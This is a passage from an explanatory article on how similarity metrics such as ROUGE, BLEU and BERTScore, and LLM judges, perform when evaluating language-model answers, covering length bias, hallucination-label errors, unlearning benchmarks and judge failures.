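The two models with the shortest answers keep their advantage even when the answers belong to other questions (last column). Subtracting each model's own floor from its rescaled F1 leaves roughly 0.08 to 0.09 for all five. Subtracting the average floor of 0.14 from every model instead leaves 0.06 to 0.13, a spread that looks like real differences between the models.

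Krishnappa and colleagues tested the length effect with a regression over all 57,640 answers:

$$x_{ij} = \alpha + \beta\, w_{ij} + e_{ij}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the score of model *i* on question *j*, $w_{ij}$ is the number of words in the answer, and $e_{ij}$ is the part of the score that length doesn't predict. They fitted one slope *β* for all the models, because a separate regression for each model would have removed every difference between the models' averages. They then recomputed Cohen's *d* on the $e_{ij}$.

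With length removed, the largest *d* between two models was only 0.09 for BERTScore precision, down from 0.63. For F1 it was 0.11, down from 0.53. For MoverScore it barely changed, from 0.37 to 0.34, so MoverScore's smaller differences between models don't come from length. But the method also removes any real difference in quality that goes along with length. If people do prefer short answers on Reddit, part of Qwen's lead was deserved.

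As a partial check, three LLM judges rated answers to 1,000 of the questions on how relevant they were to the question and how well they reflected the replies. On relevance, real answers averaged 4.1 to 4.6 out of 5 and mismatched ones 1.2, a *d* of more than 3 for every judge. Scores for how well the answers reflected the replies differed little between models, with a *d* of at most 0.16. Relevance scores differed more, with a *d* of up to 0.57, but the models with longer answers scored higher, the reverse of BERTScore's order. A developer could therefore get either ranking by choosing the evaluator.

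The study has no human ratings, so it can't show which order is right or whether any metric tracks quality. Scoring above the random floor shows only that a metric responds to whether an answer is on topic. The five models are also of similar size and may be about equally good, in which case a metric that can't separate them is correct. Krishnappa and colleagues acknowledge both points and expect the differences to change in size with models further apart in quality. Their questions are mostly matters of opinion from one busy forum, and the replies include jokes and anecdotes, so the figures may not apply to factual questions.

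### Scores from different encoders

The crowding varies by encoder, so a raw score of 0.84 from one can be worse than 0.55 from another. Zhu and Tran (2025) scored three chatbots with two encoders in *GEP*, a paper mainly about privacy attacks on medical chatbots. The table gives BERTScore F1.

| Chatbot | With RoBERTa | With BERT |
|---|---|---|
| ChatDoctor | 0.845 | 0.534 |
| ChatGPT | 0.841 | 0.545 |
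| ChatBioGPT | 0.838 | 0.566 |

The two encoders rank the chatbots in opposite orders. Rescaling would not settle this, because it preserves the order within each encoder. Zhu and Tran recommend BERT because RoBERTa gave very high scores to sentences that seemed unrelated. But BERT's lower scores don't prove that it separates good answers from bad ones any better, and the paper doesn't report how either encoder scores randomly paired sentences. Zhu and Tran also built ChatBioGPT, the chatbot that BERT ranks first.

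An earlier paper on ChatDoctor published BERTScores without naming the encoder, so Zhu and Tran had to run their own tests to work out that it was probably RoBERTa.

The meaning of a 0.86 also depends on which layer of the model produced it. *RECOM* uses layer 12 of RoBERTa-large, while the standard program uses layer 17. An example by Zhang and colleagues on the program's download page has a raw F1 of 0.959 and a rescaled F1 of 0.759, which implies a *b* of about 0.831 for layer 17. A raw score of 0.86 would therefore rescale to 0.23 at layer 12 and 0.17 at layer 17. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) compared BERTScores from each layer with human judgements of speech transcripts. A middle layer often agreed best with people, but for several models the last layer did, and the study found no way to predict which layer would be best.

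### What to report

The standard program prints a line that records most of the settings: the encoder, the layer, the idf setting, whether the scores are rescaled, and the versions of the program and of the library that runs the encoder. With the English defaults, the line begins `roberta-large_L17_no-idf`. Zhang and colleagues ask researchers to publish it, since a different library version or tokenizer can change the scores.

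The line leaves out several things that a reader needs:

- whether the score is precision, recall or F1
- how many references each question has, and whether the score is for the best match or the average
- the random floor for the same dataset, separately for each model
- the average length of the answers and of the references

Computing the floor takes only a second scoring run on shuffled answers, with no new answers or human ratings. Krishnappa and colleagues recommend also reporting length-adjusted scores when answers and references differ in length by more than a factor of two, and adjusting for length in every comparison between models.

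A full report of Mistral-7B's result would include its rescaled F1 of 0.21 against the best of a median of 14 replies, the random floor of 0.12, and the average lengths of the answers (27 words) and the replies (19 words).

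## Can any of these scores decide whether an answer is correct?

BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore can't determine by themselves whether an answer is correct. They measure similarity, and someone has to choose the score above which an answer counts as correct. Researchers often pick such a threshold and use the resulting labels to test something else, so the metric's mistakes affect results that seem unrelated to wording.

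### Thresholds as labels

Research on hallucination detection often uses ROUGE to decide whether an answer is correct. A hallucination is a fluent but false answer, and a detector tries to spot one without knowing the right answer, for instance by measuring how unsure the model was of its own words. Testing a detector takes thousands of answers labeled correct or false. Human labels are expensive, so many studies compute ROUGE-L F1 against a reference answer and label every answer that scores below 0.3 a hallucination.

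*The Illusion of Progress* (2025), a study of this practice, includes the three examples in the table. The scores follow from the ROUGE-L formula.

| Question | Reference | Model's answer | ROUGE-L F1 | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813. | 0.15 | hallucination |
| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | hallucination |
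| How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 0.50 | correct |

All three labels are wrong. No other threshold would get all three right, because the false answer has the highest score.

Correct answers that run too long are ROUGE's most frequent error in the study. Because of the length limit on F1, 2*m*/(*m* + *n*), an answer of *n* words can reach a threshold *t* against a reference of *m* words only if

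$$n \le m\left(\frac{2}{t} - 1\right)$$

With *t* = 0.3, the limit is 5.67 times the length of the reference, so any answer of six or more words to a question with a one-word reference is labelled a "hallucination", even if it is correct.

### What people found when they checked the labels

The researchers had two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, answer questions from three datasets. Three annotators then judged 200 of Mistral's answers to questions from NQ-Open, a set of real Google queries. The researchers compared these human verdicts with the ROUGE labels and with the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, which judged each answer against the reference. Refusals counted as hallucinations. The counts in the table are the ones that reproduce the published precision, recall and agreement.

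| | ROUGE-L at 0.3 | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
|---|---|---|
| False answers labeled hallucinations (of 70) | 67 | 67 |
| Correct answers labeled hallucinations (of 130) | 100 | 24 |
| Precision | 0.401 | 0.736 |
| Recall | 0.957 | 0.957 |
| Agreement with people (Cohen's kappa) | 0.142 | 0.723 |

Cohen's kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. ROUGE rejected as many false answers as the judge did, but only because it rejected almost every answer, including 100 of the 130 correct ones.

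The sample exaggerates the gap somewhat because the researchers chose answers on which ROUGE and the judge disagreed. Given the counts, though, the two can have disagreed on at most 130 of the 200. A random sample would probably contain fewer disagreements.

The labels also change with the prompt. When the prompt contained no examples, ROUGE marked 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers correct and the judge marked 39.0%. With five sample questions and short answers in the prompt, ROUGE's figure almost tripled to 20.9%, while the judge's fell slightly to 35.8%. Going by the judge, the examples improved the match in format but not the accuracy.

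### How the detectors' results changed

*The Illusion of Progress* then tested published detectors against both sets of labels. The table gives each detector's AUC for Mistral on NQ-Open without sample answers. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random correct answer.

| Detector | What it measures | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|---|
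| Answer length | number of tokens | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| eRank | spread of the model's internal vectors | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore | consistency of those vectors across several answers | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity | how improbable the model found its own words | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy | how much the meaning varies across several answers | 0.836 | 0.729 |

The paper reports a drop of up to 45.9%, which is perplexity's fall from 0.852 to 0.584 divided by the new value. Divided by the old value, the drop is 31%. Semantic entropy held up best and moved from last place to first.

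Answer length, a simple baseline, had the highest AUC with ROUGE labels. ROUGE gives long answers low scores, so anything that tracks length predicts its labels well. For Mistral, answer length had a correlation of 0.89 with Eigenscore and 0.80 with eRank, which probably explains much of their apparent success. Length also helped predict the judge's labels somewhat, because false answers tended to be longer.

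Every detector's average over the three datasets fell for Mistral, but for Llama the averages for perplexity and semantic entropy hardly changed. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, semantic entropy rose from 0.769 to 0.832 for Llama.

BERTScore would have been a worse source of labels than ROUGE. Against the judge's verdicts on all three datasets, the AUC was 0.878 for ROUGE, 0.769 for BERTScore and 0.624 for BLEU on Llama's answers, and 0.825, 0.730 and 0.682 on Mistral's. Much of the error in the ROUGE labels came from the fixed threshold. ROUGE scored a correct answer above a false one more than 80% of the time, but many correct answers still fell below the 0.3 threshold. Researchers who need a threshold can fit it to a few hundred human verdicts on answers from the same model and prompt, and would have to refit it whenever either changes.

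### Checking whether a model has forgotten something

Unlearning methods try to remove particular information from a trained model, such as private data or a copyrighted book, without retraining it from scratch. Benchmarks test these methods by asking the model about the removed information. *Position* (2026), a critique of how researchers use the term "machine unlearning", notes that the benchmark MUSE counts a low ROUGE-L score on these questions as success. *Replay What Matters* (2026), which proposes a new unlearning method, still uses MUSE's ROUGE measures.

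When testing whether a model has forgotten a fact, a low score is the goal, so a paraphrase can make a remembered fact look forgotten. Suppose the fact is "her father was a florist". A model that answers "her dad sold flowers" has remembered it, but its ROUGE-L is 0.22. A model that answers "her father was a plumber" has lost the fact but scores 0.80. *Revisiting the Past* (2025) documents both kinds of error on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors.

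Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning That Lasts*, compared ROUGE-L with human verdicts on 360 queries and found poor agreement. An LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with people almost perfectly. Using the judge instead of ROUGE changed the ranking of unlearning methods on RWKU, a benchmark about famous people. The choice of score was only part of the problem, because many models that failed to answer the original question answered a paraphrase of it.

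Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, tested the metrics without human ratings or a judge. They trained 30 models on material that contained a set of TOFU facts and 30 on similar material without them, then checked how well each metric's scores separated the two groups. ROUGE had an AUC of 0.79. Truth Ratio, which compares the probability the model gives the correct answer with the probabilities it gives wrong ones, had an AUC of 0.95. A model can get a fairly high ROUGE score by reproducing the parts of a sentence that don't contain the fact.

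### Rankings that still use similarity scores

One task in the 2026 LongEval competition asked systems to answer scientific questions from ten supplied documents, some of them irrelevant, and to cite their sources. The main metrics, ROUGE and BERTScore, compared the answers with hidden reference answers. Michaels and Johnson (2026) entered four systems, described in *DS@GT ARC at LongEval*, and also used an LLM judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check what share of each answer's claims the cited documents supported.

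| System | ROUGE F1 | BERTScore F1 | Claims supported by the cited documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 Thinking | 0.188 | 0.227 | 0.417 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 Thinking | 0.169 | 0.157 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 4 31B with selected passages | 0.132 | 0.118 | 0.741 |
| The same, with filtering and citation checks | 0.126 | 0.076 | 0.758 |

The two rankings are exact opposites. (The BERTScores are low because the organizers evidently used the rescaled version; their own baseline scored −0.118.) Michaels and Johnson conclude that the two stronger models found the right documents but wrote largely from memory.

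The last column shows that a reader couldn't verify GPT-5.5's answers from the citations, but those answers could still be correct, since a claim written from memory can be true. The evidence is also limited, with 47 questions and one judge that nobody had checked against people, and the filtering and citation checks brought no significant gain over plain Gemma. But as in the cancer registry study, the similarity scores penalized caution, because the filtered system lost points when it declined to answer questions its passages didn't cover.

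Medical error correction uses an average of three scores. In the MEDIQA-CORR 2024 competition, systems had to decide whether a clinical note contained an error, find the sentence and correct it. Ahmed, Jerome and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Large Language Models with RAG-enabled Dynamic Prompting*, scored corrections from nine models with

$$\text{AggScore} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(\text{ROUGE-1} + \text{BERTScore} + \text{BLEURT})$$

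and compared them with two physicians from an earlier study, who had reviewed partly different notes.

| | Correct on whether the note has an error | ROUGE-1 | BERTScore | BLEURT | AggScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor 1 | 0.796 | 0.386 | 0.465 | 0.507 | 0.453 |
| Doctor 2 | 0.716 | 0.726 | 0.732 | 0.678 | 0.712 |
| o1-mini, the best model at correction | 0.723 | 0.673 | 0.707 | 0.683 | 0.688 |

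Doctor 1 was better at detecting errors than the other doctor and all nine models, yet seven of the models had a higher correction score. Doctor 1 may have written worse corrections or just written them in a different style, and we can't tell which from the score. In an example from the competition's data, a 14-word sentence names the wrong heart condition, aortic stenosis instead of hypertrophic cardiomyopathy. Leaving the sentence unchanged gives a ROUGE-1 of 0.86, since 12 of the 14 words match the corrected version. A doctor who writes only "hypertrophic cardiomyopathy" gets 0.25.

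Averaging the three metrics doesn't reliably cancel their errors, because those errors aren't independent. All three compare the text with the same reference, so a short correction or an unusual phrasing tends to lower them together, as it seems to have done for Doctor 1.

### Other ways to check an answer

Four kinds of method try to judge the answer more directly.

| Method | How it works | Cost | Known failures |
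|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | predicts whether one text follows from another | a small model on one graphics card | a true detail doesn't follow from a reference that omits it |
| Learned metric | predicts a human rating | a small model on one graphics card | results vary by dataset; weak on wrong numbers |
| LLM judge with a reference | reads the question, reference and answer, then gives a verdict | one model call per answer | rejects some correct answers; depends on a correct reference |
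| LLM judge with a rubric | rates the answer on listed criteria, often against source documents | up to one call per criterion | can give high ratings to damaged answers |

Entailment models address a weakness of BERTScore, which can give "the drug is not safe" a high score against "the drug is safe" even though one doesn't follow from the other. But their training data is mostly pairs of full sentences, and a reference answer may be as short as "1813". *The Illusion of Progress* tested SummaC, which splits texts into sentences before checking entailment. SummaC's AUC against the judge's verdicts was 0.78 for both models, below ROUGE's.

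The same comparison included UniEval, a learned metric for several aspects of quality. It reached 0.933 on Llama's answers when the prompt contained sample answers, the best result of any metric there, but only 0.706 on Mistral's answers when the prompt contained none. BLEURT was similarly inconsistent on medical answers.

LLM judges usually agree with people more than similarity metrics do, as they did in the rare-disease study and on most of MORQA's medical datasets. Rahnamoun and Shamsfard (2025), in *Multi-Layered Evaluation Using a Fusion of Metrics and LLMs as Judges*, measured how much of that advantage remains on short factual questions when the answers are shortened before the metrics score them. They took about 2,300 answers from five older systems, with human verdicts, and counted an answer as correct if its score was at least 0.5. They then repeated the test after a small question-answering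 model had cut each answer to its key phrase, for example from "Germany defeated Argentina 1-0 in the 1990 FIFA World Cup Final" to "Argentina". The table gives the share of verdicts that matched the human ones.

| Metric or judge | Natural Questions, full answers | Natural Questions, key phrase | TriviaQA, full answers | TriviaQA, key phrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.36 | 0.57 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
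| ROUGE-L | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.29 | 0.56 |
| BERTScore | 0.50 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| METEOR | 0.42 | 0.79 | 0.30 | 0.93 |
| Sentence embeddings | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.55 | 0.94 |
| GPT-4o, no reference | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| GPT-4o with reference | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

BLEU's score of 0.20 on full TriviaQA answers means that it rejected nearly all of them and that about 80% were correct. A program that accepted every answer would therefore have scored about 0.80, well above any similarity metric's score on full answers. With key phrases instead of full answers, sentence embeddings came within two points of GPT-4o on TriviaQA and matched it on Natural Questions.

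Rahnamoun and Shamsfard then combined the methods in two steps. The first step accepts the key phrases that exact match and BLEU can confirm, and the second puts the rest to a vote among three other metrics or judges. The first step settled 40.4% of the Natural Questions answers with 99% accuracy and 65.7% of the TriviaQA answers with 100% accuracy, using very little computation. When GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and word recall voted on the rest, overall accuracy was 0.87 on Natural Questions and 0.97 on TriviaQA, one or two points above the best single judge. Using only word-matching metrics for the vote gave 0.81 and 0.92.

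The shortcut depends on the reference phrase appearing in the answer. Rahnamoun and Shamsfard note that the phrase usually appeared in their data, and that the method may fail on correct answers that use another term. The method is also of little use for rationales or explanations, which can't be reduced to a phrase.

### How judges fail

A language model used as a judge can be too generous. *YESciEval* (D'Souza, Babaei Giglou and Münch, 2025) tested this with answers that language models had written from the abstracts of scientific papers. Four open models rated each answer from 1 to 5 on nine criteria, including correctness, completeness and readability. The researchers then damaged the answers. To test correctness, they added a sentence from an answer on a related topic in the mild version and unrelated sports news in the extreme version.

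Llama 3.1 8B still rated the answers containing sports news above 4 out of 5 for correctness. Training it on ratings of undamaged answers raised its ratings even more, and training it on damaged answers alone made them too low. Only training on a mixture of both worked, and the model then rated undamaged answers fairly high, mildly damaged ones around 3 and badly damaged ones around 1.

Those last values are close to the targets that D'Souza and colleagues set for training, and the test used the same kinds of damage as in training. The result shows that a small judge can learn to notice particular faults, but the study had no human ratings, so we don't know whether the judge's ratings match those of scientists. The researchers estimate that a commercial judge would have cost at least 1,000 euros or dollars for their roughly 45,000 ratings, or about two cents each.

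When a judge and a human label disagree, the label may be wrong. Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026), in *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check news summaries for claims that the article didn't support. The summaries came from two datasets with human labels, QAGS-C and SummEval, and each model agreed with 86% to 89% of the labels. Two people then reviewed 141 cases in which the models and the label did not all agree.

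| Who disagreed | Reviewers sided with the model or models, QAGS-C | SummEval |
|---|---|---|
| Both models against the label | 15 of 21 | 55 of 63 |
| Gemini alone | 6 of 8 | 20 of 27 |
| GPT-5 Mini alone | 1 of 12 | 3 of 10 |

When both models contradicted the label, the reviewers usually found the label wrong. GPT-5 Mini on its own was unreliable in one direction. In 19 of the cases, it alone marked a summary as free of unsupported claims, and the reviewers agreed with it in one of them.

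The review probably favors the models. The reviewers were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' reasons before deciding. They also looked only at disagreements, so they missed any error the models and the label shared. Still, every correlation or accuracy figure for a metric depends on human labels, and some of those labels are wrong.

### Where a similarity score is still useful

Similarity scores work well for regression checks, which test whether a change to a system has altered its output. After updating a prompt or a software library, a developer can rerun the same few thousand questions and compare the new answers with the old ones in seconds, using the old answers as references. A sharp drop in score shows which answers to read first, but not whether they have become better or worse.

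They can also catch off-topic answers. In the Reddit study, sentence embeddings clearly separated real answers from mismatched ones, though the LLM judges separated them more clearly. An exact match with a short reference is strong evidence that an answer is correct, so a program can accept those answers and send only the rest to a judge.

Overlap is the right measure when the question is about wording. MUSE also gives a model the opening of a text it was supposed to forget and uses ROUGE-L to compare the model's continuation with the original. A high score means the model is reproducing the text, which is what a copyright holder wants to know, though a low score doesn't rule out a close paraphrase.

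Finally, researchers comparing a new system with results from 2019 may have to rely on BLEU, ROUGE or BERTScore, because the older system's answers are often no longer available for a judge to read. The comparison is fair only if the references and settings match.
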